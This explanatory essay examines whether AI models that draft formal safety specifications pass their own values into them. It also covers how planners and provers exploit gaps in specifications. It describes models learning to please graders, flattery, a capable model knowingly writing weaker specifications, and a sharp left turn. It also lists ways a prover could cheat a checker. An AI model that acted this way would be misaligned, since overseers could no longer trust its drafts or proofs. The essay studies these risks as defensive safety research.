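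Claude did not always favor the more restrictive response. When a model refused to retell a Holocaust survivor's memoir in slang and emojis for her great-grandchild, Gemini accepted the refusal, but Claude counted it as a violation because the family owned the text and had a legitimate purpose. So an engineer could not correct for a judge's leanings by making its verdicts stricter or more lenient by a fixed amount.

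It is harder to say how much of this is due to values. The spec is ambiguous in places, and people would also disagree about these cases, so some of the differences come from its wording. The study did find patterns by developer. Ethical responsibility appeared more often in responses from Claude models, efficiency in those from OpenAI's models, and emotional depth in those from Gemini and Grok. On other values, such as business effectiveness, the developers' models did not differ clearly. A Claude model identified and named the values, so its own outlook may have influenced the labels. The researchers also list several possible causes, including pretraining data, later alignment data and the developers' different specs, but the study's design can't separate their effects.

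All twelve models are now old, but *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It again found differences on some moral dimensions, this time between models from Chinese providers and the rest, though it treats these results as exploratory. Switching from English to Chinese also changed a model's profile, which suggests that the language a requirement is written in could affect its formal version. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers weigh values such as care, loyalty and authority differently, and that each developer's larger models were further from the human average than its smaller ones. If that pattern holds, a more capable model won't necessarily have values closer to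 those of the people whose requirement it drafts. But neither study gave its models a shared set of principles to apply.

### Scores, checklists and code

Reward models are related to specifications, and researchers have studied them more closely. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training and is supposed to represent human preferences. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's leanings survive this training.

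In one study, ten leading reward models scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and their highest-scoring answers still differed, with variations of "freedom" for Llama and of "love" for Gemma.

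To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed over about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 or more human comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely faded, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The original language models differed in the same way, and the difference generally grew with model size.

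This is the clearest causal evidence available, because only the starting model varied. The difference is also relevant to specifications, because neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer. But the evidence comes from reward models, which are retrained language models, whereas a specification is text that a language model writes. Giving a one-word answer is also very different from setting a dose limit.

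A rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer, is closer to a specification, and developers increasingly have models write them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. A judge model then chose between the answers, using either a rubric it had written or one written by human experts. Across seven judges, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, rose from 60.4 to 82.5 per cent.

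The gap was widest on safety. Using its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in only 25 to 29 per cent of the safety pairs, far worse than guessing, compared with about 90 per cent using human rubrics. The test included only about 80 safety pairs. The researchers had also deliberately kept cases in which the worse answer looked better on the surface, so the figures overstate how badly such rubrics do in ordinary use.

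In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards one that assumes 3 per cent and calculates the savings. A drafting model makes a similar assumption when it writes 40 mg into a pump's specification without consulting the hospital.

*RubricBench* attributes the gap to misaligned values, but simple omissions would produce it too. All seven judges wrote poor rubrics, and this shared weakness is not evidence that each passes on its own values. Comparing different models' rubrics is more informative. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, summarises a study called GER-Eval, which found that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but diverge sharply from other models' rubrics. Either inherited values or inherited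 stylistic habits would produce this pattern.

Code that makes decisions about people is even closer to a safety specification, because it turns a vague request into exact rules. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, had nine models write functions that score job applicants, college applicants and patients waiting for treatment. Each prompt included an unbiased example and a partly written function, but didn't mention fairness. The inputs for patients included medical facts, such as the severity of symptoms, but also gender, race, income and insurance status. The researchers counted a program as biased if it adjusted the score differently for different groups, for example by adding a point for insured patients.

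By this measure, 64 per cent of the programs were biased when the models wrote them directly, and 40 per cent when the models reasoned in writing first. Biased reasoning often led to biased code, most often in the medical tasks (56 per cent of the time). Some code was biased even though the reasoning before it was not.

So models put unrequested judgments about people into exact rules. The study's rates probably don't carry over to current drafting models, since its largest model had 32 billion parameters. Listing race and income among a function's inputs also makes a model more likely to use them. The measure doesn't distinguish favoring a group from disfavoring it, so a program that moves uninsured patients up the queue counts as biased too. Some hospitals might want that priority, so whether to give it is a value gap, which the model filled without asking.

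### A direct test

Christian and colleagues varied the source of a model's values but looked at scores, while Sun and colleagues looked at written rules without varying the values. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters a drafting model's values and compares its formal specifications with those of the original model. The evidence makes it likely that values carry over into drafts, but does not show how large the effect is.

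Most of the tools for such an experiment exist. It needs two versions of one model, the original and an altered one, and a set of requirements that both of them draft. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then compare the drafts. Let *A* be the original's draft, *B* the altered version's, and *C* the background facts, for example that doses can't be negative. The solver tries to satisfy two formulas:

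- *C* and *A* and not *B*, a case that only the original's draft accepts;
- *C* and *B* and not *A*, a case that only the altered version's draft accepts.

Suppose *A* limits the pump to 40 mg a day and *B* limits it to 60 mg. A search for behavior that *A* allows and *B* forbids finds nothing. The reverse search might return a day on which the patient receives 50 mg. The two searches show which version is more permissive and give an example that a nurse could judge. Hall and Eiers already use this pair of searches to find disagreements among one model's drafts of the same requirement.

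Those disagreements also show why a single pair of drafts would prove nothing, since two versions could differ by chance. Each version has to draft every requirement many times. Let *d*(*X*, *Y*) be the probability that a random draft from version *X* and another from version *Y* differ in meaning. The effect of the altered values is then the disagreement between the versions beyond what each shows with itself:

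*d*(original, altered) − ½ [*d*(original, original) + *d*(altered, altered)].

Suppose the original version writes a limit of 40 mg in eight drafts out of ten and 60 mg in the other two. Two of its drafts, picked at random, differ with probability 0.32. If the altered version writes 60 mg in eight drafts out of ten and 40 mg in the other two, two of its drafts also differ with probability 0.32, but a draft from the original and a draft from the altered version differ with probability 0.68. The excess is 0.36. It would be zero if both versions wrote 40 mg at the same rate.

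The training that changes the model's values should contain no formulas and no medicine, because otherwise it could teach the model a different dose limit. Suitable models may already exist. Nadaf worked with published versions of a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice and on extreme sports. A 14-billion-parameter model may draft too poorly, but researchers could fine-tune a stronger one the same way. Each altered version also needs a control fine-tuned on the same amount of sensible advice, since any fine-tuning can change a model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched controls of this kind and measures capability alongside misalignment.

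Differences in capability also lead models to write different formulas. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model working with the assertion that every element of an array is zero. The model wrote a version that also allowed the value 1, and the verifier passed it. The draft was unfaithful, but it is not evidence about the model's values. To separate capability from values, the test set should mix requirements that leave a value judgment to the drafter with requirements that leave nothing open.

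| Where the excess disagreement appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The altered values did not reach the drafts, or the test was too small to detect it |
| On all kinds of requirement | Fine-tuning damaged the model's drafting |
| On value gaps, for the altered version and its twin alike | Fine-tuning of any kind shifts these choices |
| On value gaps, for the altered version only, and towards more risk | The drafts inherited the altered values |

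Researchers could repeat the run with the missing value stated in the requirement, for instance by giving θ for each group of patients. If the two versions then agree, the original disagreement came from leaving that value out.

The choice of variables is a harder problem. A solver can compare drafts only if they use the same variables, and Hall and Eiers gave their model a fixed list of 85. If the list has no variable for terminal illness, neither version can write an exception for dying patients, and the test will miss any difference in whether they would have made one. But if the list includes that variable, both versions get a hint that it matters. In a second round, each version could choose its own variables and people could match them up afterwards, though the matching would depend on human judgment.

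The solver and the verifier use only a draft's meaning, but text can carry a model's traits in other ways. In subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examines, a model prompted to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. This effect would matter for specifications only if developers trained the next drafting model on old drafts.

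Even a large, careful experiment that found no excess would not rule out that the altered model still knew what a hospital would want and wrote that down, regardless of what it would have chosen itself.

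## Whether the drafting model needs good values or only knowledge of ours

A model whose values differ from a hospital's might still write the specification the hospital wants, because it knows what the hospital wants. Similarly, a nurse who thinks a patient foolish to refuse morphine can still record the refusal accurately. This is the best reply to the worry that a drafting model's values will influence the proof. On this view, the model only has to predict what people would accept, not share their values, and models get better at prediction as they become more capable.

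### Knowing and caring

The dispute behind this reply is older than the idea of having models draft specifications. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people want much more than they manage to put into a wish. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that brings about any outcome its user can formally define. A user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be further from the building's centre, and throwing her out of the building satisfies the request. The machine also has a regret button, and it makes any future in which the user presses that button extremely unlikely. A falling beam that kills the user before he reaches the button also meets that condition.

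Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem easier than MIRI's researchers once expected. An AI that merely understands human values is of limited use, he wrote, because it might lie about them or stay silent. People need a function they can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. GPT-4 already gave sensible answers to such questions in plain text, and Barnett thought its successors would soon judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those answers. He treated getting an AI to care as a separate problem and left open how hard it would be.

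Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the essay that he had not doubted at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder because all of it had to end up there. He compared progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but a lack of good ones isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

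Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had earlier summed up the worry in the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". In the replies to Barnett's essay, he asked for concrete ways a good grasp of language would help people control a superintelligence. Another commenter observed that a short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment.

### What changes when the model only drafts

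Guaranteed-safe AI offers a concrete use, of the kind Bensinger asked for, for a model's knowledge of human values. The planner doesn't have to care about the specification, because the verifier rejects any plan without a proof that it complies. The knowledge is also available in time, since a drafting model can write the specification before anyone switches the planner on. Bensinger originally warned that a superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes only after they had written its goals, when it was too late to consult it. He has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

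So Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against the planner, but it still applies to the drafting model. A model that can predict what a hospital would accept can also predict what a careless manufacturer or a nervous lawyer would write. Training must also give it a disposition to write what the hospital would accept.

The disposition is at least simpler than human values as a whole. One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that a goal's simplicity matters only in comparison with rival goals that would do equally well in training. As a model's knowledge grows, every goal becomes easier to specify, including the bad ones, so human values gain no advantage. But the same commenter thought that pure prediction might be simpler than human values by that measure.

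Others in the discussion doubted the distinction. Stephen McAleese saw no clear line between a model's predictions and its preferences, and another commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer. A hospital doesn't have to settle that question, because it needs an accurate draft whatever leads the model to write one. Vojta Kovarik's comment is more useful here. He accepted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but said the difficulty was getting powerful models to do so robustly. Among other things, their concern has to extend correctly to new situations and not turn into seeking approval.

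### Drafts that graders approve

Developers commonly train models on graders' verdicts. For a drafting model, the grader might be a pharmacist who accepts or rejects each specification. Her verdict is about the document, but intent concerns what she would say about the patients it affects, so the two can differ on anything she doesn't examine.

Suppose one patient in twenty is dying, and graders test each draft on ten random patients. The probability that none of the ten is dying is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In those cases, graders don't mark a draft down for lacking an exception for dying patients. Including the exception makes a draft longer and gives graders more to object to. Over thousands of drafts, training could teach the model to leave such exceptions out, even if it would correctly predict, when asked, that the pharmacist wants one.

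In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about today's models in general. Training on human feedback rewards an answer for its effect on the evaluator, and they give flattery as a familiar example of the misalignment they fear. More capable models still have this problem because they are also better at predicting what graders will pass.

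Developers could reduce the problem by having people grade cases instead of documents. The pharmacist would judge whether a particular patient's day on the pump was acceptable, and developers would reward the model when the formula gave the same verdict. This brings the training target much closer to what people intend, but somebody still has to think of including the dying patients among the cases. The objection is therefore serious for a model that learned to draft mainly from reviewers' approval, and weaker for one that learned from verdicts on a wide range of cases.

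### Whether honest reporting keeps up with knowledge

A model might report intent faithfully in ordinary cases but not in strange ones, even though it understands both equally well. This is an instance of a more general worry that capabilities generalize further than alignment. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but the good conduct it learned there does not.

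His reason is that very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. False beliefs lead to failure almost everywhere, so training on any broad mixture of tasks pulls a system towards accurate reasoning. He calls this an attractor well. The system's reasoning could serve any goal, and he sees no comparable pull towards what people want. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but when people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

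For a drafting model, the argument would be that medical data will correct its mistakes about how morphine affects breathing, but not a habit of writing what graders pass instead of what the hospital wants. At worst, a capable model with its own aims might knowingly write a weaker specification than people intended.

Soares's claim is hard to test. He says that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against it, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. Evolution is also a single, imperfect example. Soares grants that people who can foresee a problem and adjust the training have a better chance than natural selection did.

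*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the prediction more concrete by splitting it into three claims. They are that capabilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work will then fail, and that people will be unable to intervene. Whether the change is sudden and whether it happens in all domains at once are separate questions.

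Drafting can go wrong without a sudden leap in capabilities. It only takes a model that knows more about an unfamiliar case than it puts into the formula. But people have a better chance to intervene, because a draft does nothing until somebody adopts it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. The review is mostly pessimistic, but drafting is one of the more hopeful cases, because a model that only drafts documents is under much closer supervision than the autonomous systems Soares describes.

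Emergent misalignment, in which a little narrow training changes how a model answers on unrelated subjects, gives some reason to think that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge remains. A hospital could test for this by asking the drafting model to predict the staff's verdict on a particular case, such as a dying woman who receives 50 mg in a day, and comparing the prediction with the model's formula. If the model predicts that the staff would accept the dose but its formula forbids it, then the model did not apply what it knew when drafting. The comparison would reveal carelessness and the habits that graders encourage, but it would miss a change that had also affected the model's predictions.

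### When there is nothing to predict

Intent includes judgments people have not yet made, many of which are easy to predict. For example, probably no hospital has a written policy against pumps that give ten times the prescribed dose on a patient's birthday, but every hospital would forbid them, however the question was worded.

Other verdicts depend on which question is asked. A hospital committee asked whether the pump should leave a dying woman in severe pain might say no. If asked on another day whether a pump should ever give a dose that could stop a patient's breathing, it might also say no. If only such a dose would relieve the woman's pain, the two answers conflict, though neither rests on a factual mistake.

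The committee's verdict on a case may depend on how the question is worded, what information comes with it and who is in the room. Intent is settled on a case if the verdict is the same for every reasonable way of asking. Where intent is unsettled, a perfect predictor would know the verdict for each way of asking but would still have no single verdict to put into the formula. Somebody has to choose a way of asking, and that choice is a value judgment. Greater capability doesn't remove the need for it, because the predictor already has all the relevant facts.

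Barnett asked only for an AI to judge outcomes about as well as people do, and thought a higher standard unreasonable. That seems fair for settled cases, but in unsettled ones people have no single judgment for the model to match.

One way to pick an answer is to take the verdict people would reach if they knew more and thought for longer. Soares prefers specifying a process of this kind to writing down the nature of goodness by hand, though he considers it far too difficult a goal for humanity's first highly capable AI. The process also may not produce a single answer, because two members of the committee could reflect for a year and end up further apart, or reach different conclusions depending on which question they started from.

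A draft can create the intent it predicts. Suppose the model predicts that the staff would accept a limit of 40 mg, and the hospital adopts it. A year later the staff are used to 40 mg and would defend it. If the model had predicted 60 mg, they might have got used to that instead. Either prediction would then have come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Bengio and colleagues discuss self-fulfilling predictions in general terms. They propose that separate code choose among them using explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lower probability of harm, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

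Better training might remove the other two difficulties but not this one, which affects only some of the cases a specification covers. A good predictor could also identify many unsettled cases and flag to the hospital that its answer depends on how someone asks. The hospital could then decide for itself, which is better than having a model guess.

### A predictor without goals

If the trouble with ordinary models is that training gives them unintended habits and aims, a developer might try to build a model that has none. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to try to build such a model, called Scientist AI. His *Introducing LawZero* describes it as a system without goals or memory that estimates how probable one statement is, given others.

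The first step is to sort the training data. Direct measurements, computed results and proved statements count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A doctor's post that 60 mg a day is safe goes in as "this doctor wrote that 60 mg a day is safe", so the system doesn't learn the claim as a fact.

The predictor then learns to estimate

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*),

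the probability of a statement *y* given the context *x* and the data *D*. Whenever the data contain a claim, the system has to consider the truth of that claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. This forces it to form a view on whether 60 mg really is safe. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that users can then ask what the system takes to be true, and not merely what a person would say.

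Finally, developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. It may predict that an answer will please a pharmacist, but training does not reward it for pleasing her.

A network could still acquire hidden aims by accident, and Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove, under stated conditions, that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. They argue, but do not prove, that both numbers are small. For *R*, Bengio compares deception to winning at Go by random play. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Serious deception would likewise require a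 long series of coordinated false answers. *C* should be small because training contains no signal that favours predictors with harmful effects.

Such a predictor could help with drafting even if it never wrote a formula. Another program would propose candidate formulas, and the predictor would estimate how likely the staff are to accept what each one allows. Suppose it estimates a 0.8 probability that they would accept 50 mg in a day for a dying patient, and 0.1 for a surgical patient. The probability that a formula is wrong about a case is the probability that the staff would disagree with its allowing or forbidding that case.

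| Candidate formula | Dying patient, 50 mg | Surgical patient, 50 mg | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg for everyone | Forbids: 0.8 | Forbids: 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 60 mg for everyone | Allows: 0.2 | Allows: 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 40 mg, but 60 mg for dying patients | Allows: 0.2 | Forbids: 0.1 | 0.3 |

The formula with the exception scores best, and this result didn't require a grader to approve of a longer document. The table counts all errors equally, but a hospital would probably consider allowing a dangerous dose worse than forbidding an acceptable one. The predictor can't determine how much worse.

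If the design works, it removes the causes of the first two objections, because no grader's approval shapes the answers and the same training produces both the system's knowledge and its reports. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements.

There remain cases where people have not settled what they intend. The system Bengio and colleagues propose would store "torture is wrong" as something that people have said, and they offer no guarantee that it would arrive at moral truth. They leave the definition of the harmful event to people. They write that getting this definition right in a way that withstands optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their own guardrail can manage with an imperfect definition, but guaranteed-safe AI requires a drafting model to supply one that withstands a planner's optimization.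 Bengio said in his 2025 talk that right and wrong should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one.

### How far Scientist AI has got

LawZero launched in June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that by July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The safety paper from the same month states what sorting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it, and LawZero was still proposing experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Critics say that frontier models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could come too late to matter.

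Even a finished system could serve the wrong people. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has set up a board partly because of this risk. A predictor of what people would accept would also be unfair if the people whose verdicts it predicts were chosen unfairly.

The safety argument also fits drafting badly. It covers harms that take many coordinated false answers, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states explicitly that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. If a specification gets θ, the highest acceptable risk, wrong through such a mistake, the error applies to every patient on the pump until somebody corrects it, whereas a chatbot's mistake affects one conversation.

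Intent is hard to predict because nobody can observe it directly. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions and beliefs among the variables whose probability one can only infer, and argue that the system, given enough computation, can tell whether that probability lies within a certain range. An honest answer about the dying woman might be that the chance of the staff accepting 50 mg is between 40 and 70 per cent. From that answer the hospital could see where it has a decision to make, but the drafter still would not know which limit to write.

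When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the system's internal statements would drift. For example, "the staff would accept this" might gradually come to mean "the staff would not complain". He suggested checking that the statements mean what a normal language model would take them to mean. Applied to a drafting model, this test would treat a normal model's reading of "accept" as the correct one.

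## What happens when a planner works against a flawed specification

A drafting model that knows what people want and reports it honestly will still make occasional mistakes. The harm they do depends on how the planner chooses among the plans the specification allows. A planner that chose at random would rarely pick one of the few plans allowed by mistake, but one that searches for the highest-scoring plan can end up picking such a plan every time.

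### Ten plans in a million

Suppose a planner can choose among a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. The specification accepts all 999,000 harmless plans and rejects 990 of the harmful ones, so it wrongly accepts ten. It classifies 99.999 per cent of plans correctly. An accepted plan picked at random is harmful with probability 10/999,010, or about 1 in 100,000.

But the planner has a task, such as delivering parcels quickly, and it looks for the compliant plan that scores highest. If the ten harmful plans score best, it picks one of them every time. The chosen plan meets the specification, so the verifier hasn't failed.

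Most ways of improving the specification barely help here. If reviewers close nine of the ten gaps, only one in a million compliant plans is harmful, yet the planner still picks the remaining harmful plan. Random testing is also unlikely to reveal the danger. A tester who examined 1,000 random plans that complied with the original specification would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful one.

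The calculation assumes that the harmful plans that slip through score higher on the task than all the harmless ones. If scores had nothing to do with harm, the best plan would be harmful one time in 100,000, the same as a plan picked at random. We can model the cases in between by assuming that the harmless plans' scores follow a bell curve and the ten harmful plans' scores follow the same curve, shifted up by some number of standard deviations.

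| Average advantage of the harmful plans | Chance that the best compliant plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.08% |
| 2 standard deviations | 3% |
| 3 standard deviations | 29% |
| 4 standard deviations | 87% |

So harmful plans have to be much better at the task than safe ones before they dominate. On some tasks they won't be. A delivery robot that crashes delivers nothing, so a planner will avoid most crashes whether or not a rule forbids them. But people often write a safety rule because breaking it would help with the task. A robot that drives along a crowded pavement may save a lot of time, and an infusion pump that is allowed to exceed a daily limit can relieve more pain. In such cases, the harmful plans that the specification fails to rule out are likely to have a large advantage.

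The planner's ability also matters. Suppose the ten harmful plans do outrank all the others, but the planner can examine only a random sample of compliant plans. With a sample of 1,000, it chooses a harmful plan about 1 per cent of the time, and with 100,000, about 63 per cent of the time. A specification could therefore work well for years with a weak planner and fail soon after a stronger one replaces it, even though the specification is unchanged.

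### Goodhart's law and the missing variable

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975. People often state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Dalrymple and colleagues cite several formal studies of the law, including a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the objective given to an AI system mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

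Suppose a delivery service divides ten units of effort between speed and care, and its owner values the result as speed multiplied by care. It starts with 2 units on speed and 8 on care, which is worth 16. An optimiser that counts only speed first moves to 5 and 5, worth 25. It then continues to 9 and 1, worth 9, and finally to 10 and 0, worth nothing. This kind of error is hard to notice because the results improve at first.

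A safety specification is bounded, so once a plan complies, the planner gains nothing by satisfying it further, but it is still under pressure to do better on the task. The planner will respect a minimum level of care if the specification sets one, but if the specification omits care, the planner can sacrifice all of it for speed, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Developers could reduce the risk of harm by having the planner choose at random from the best tenth of compliant plans. In the example of a million plans, the chance of harm would then fall from certainty to about one in 10,000, even if all ten harmful plans were in that tenth. However, the planner would choose a somewhat worse plan on most days.

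Some omissions don't reflect the drafter's judgment, because nobody knows how to express the missing feature as a formula. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes this problem for the software that runs machine-learning models. A proof can show that a new way of discarding stored data uses less memory, but not that a language model's answers remain good. Answer quality depends on statistics of the data that researchers don't fully understand, and only a benchmark measures it. A planner that had to satisfy only the proof could save memory by making the answers worse.

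### Provers that solved the wrong problem

Mathematics provides good evidence of what a strong search does with a faulty formal statement. AI provers attempt many formal statements, and mathematicians can usually tell afterwards whether a statement was the one they intended. The prover corresponds to the planner and the statement to the specification.

A very small slip can make a specification wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows a short version in the proof language Lean that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. A prover allowed to either prove or disprove it would find the disproof at once, and the checker would correctly accept it.

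Errors like this turn up regularly in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics. Provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and people who inspect the results mainly find errors in the statements themselves.

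Faulty statements can be rare and still account for most of a prover's apparent successes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 open problems have a faulty formal version. Faulty versions are often easy to settle, so suppose the prover settles 18 of them, along with 1 per cent of the 980 correct ones, or about ten. Nearly two thirds of its results then concern the wrong problem, although only 2 per cent of the statements were faulty. This can happen even if the prover doesn't search for mistakes.

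The two most common types of error in the collection make up 83 per cent of the total. In both, the original problem was clear but its translation into formal language was wrong. In other cases the original left something out. Erdős problem 978, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, asks whether certain expressions take infinitely many values that no large power divides. After several attempts to formalise it, mathematicians had to add conditions to the original question. Mathematicians often leave out trivial exceptions without saying so, because a human reader knows to ignore them.

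Sometimes a single word has several exact meanings and a prover settles only some of them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, examined the nine in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They found that the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. For two others, it had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

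The remaining one, problem 741, depends on the word "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may never approach a single value as the range of numbers grows. Of the numbers up to 999, 11 per cent begin with the digit 1, but of the numbers up to 1,999, 56 per cent do, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. Mathematicians therefore distinguish an upper density, a lower density and an exact density, which exists only when the other two agree. All three give legitimate formal versions of the same English sentence, but the agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The claim for lower density is still open.

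A flawed statement can still lead to a sound result. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption that could have made the problem easier. An AI prover called Aristotle solved it without using the assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures*.

Stricter checkers make the wording of the statement even more important. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator, which its developers designed to withstand a prover that tries to cheat. A prover might submit a proof of a similar but easier theorem, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Comparator blocks all of these by requiring the statement and definitions to match the approved ones exactly and by allowing only Lean's standard axioms. A prover could then cheat only by exploiting flaws in the checking software or errors already present in the approved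 statement. An AI pipeline wrote 18 of the benchmark's statements, and Bloom reviewed each of them himself.

Mathematics is also more forgiving than safety, for two reasons. First, a faulty statement in a benchmark wastes some computing time and perhaps leads to an embarrassing announcement, and then somebody corrects it. Second, for a famous theorem, proving the formal statement is some evidence that the statement is right. A careless version of a deep theorem is often false, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, so no proof of it can exist. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. Xena considers that proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's formal statement is correct.

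An unexpectedly easy proof that a system meets its safety specification should make people suspicious, because a permissive draft is easier to satisfy.

This also affects how developers should train drafting models. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a system for mathematics and computer science in which a translating model and a prover improve together. A translated statement counts as correct and becomes training data if the prover proves it and it is as useful for proving other statements as its informal original. That is sensible for theorems, but a model that learned to draft safety specifications from the planner's successes would learn to write permissive ones.

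### The same misjudgement in a document and in an agent

A specification can be wrong, but so can the judgment of an AI agent that has no specification. A fair comparison uses the same mistake in both cases. Suppose a model believes that a household robot should always leave a fallen man alone if he tells it to go away. That is wrong when he has hit his head and is confused. The model might write this belief into a specification, or it might control the robot itself and act on it.

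When a rule is written in a document, a reviewer can ask about the man with the head injury and add a condition before any robot goes into service. If an accident reveals the problem later, one amendment corrects every robot and leaves the other rules unchanged. Retraining an agent is less precise. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

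Until somebody amends it, though, the document applies exactly as written. An agent that notices the man's blood and slurred speech might decide that his refusal doesn't count. The same model might never have thought of head injuries while writing a general rule, because judging a visible case takes less foresight than listing every case in advance. A specification can therefore be worse than the judgment of the model that wrote it.

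Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Across a whole fleet of robots, suppose ten confused people a day tell a robot to go away. A flawed document gets all ten cases wrong. An agent with the same mistaken belief, but able to respond to what it sees, might get three wrong. If reviewers have an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw before the document takes effect, the expected number of errors with a document is two a day. More generally, let *r* be the chance that review removes the flaw and *q* the share of cases the agent gets wrong. The document does better on average when

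1 − *r* < *q*.

Here review has to catch the flaw more than 70 per cent of the time for the document to cause fewer errors on average than the agent. Even then, the risks differ. The agent makes about three errors a day, while the document will probably cause none but has a one-in-five chance of causing ten a day until somebody notices.

If a thousand robots run the same model, they share its mistaken belief, so their errors will tend to occur in the same kinds of case, much as a flaw in a document affects everyone who follows it. Copies of one AI agent therefore lack the protection offered by many separate human judges, whose errors partly cancel out.

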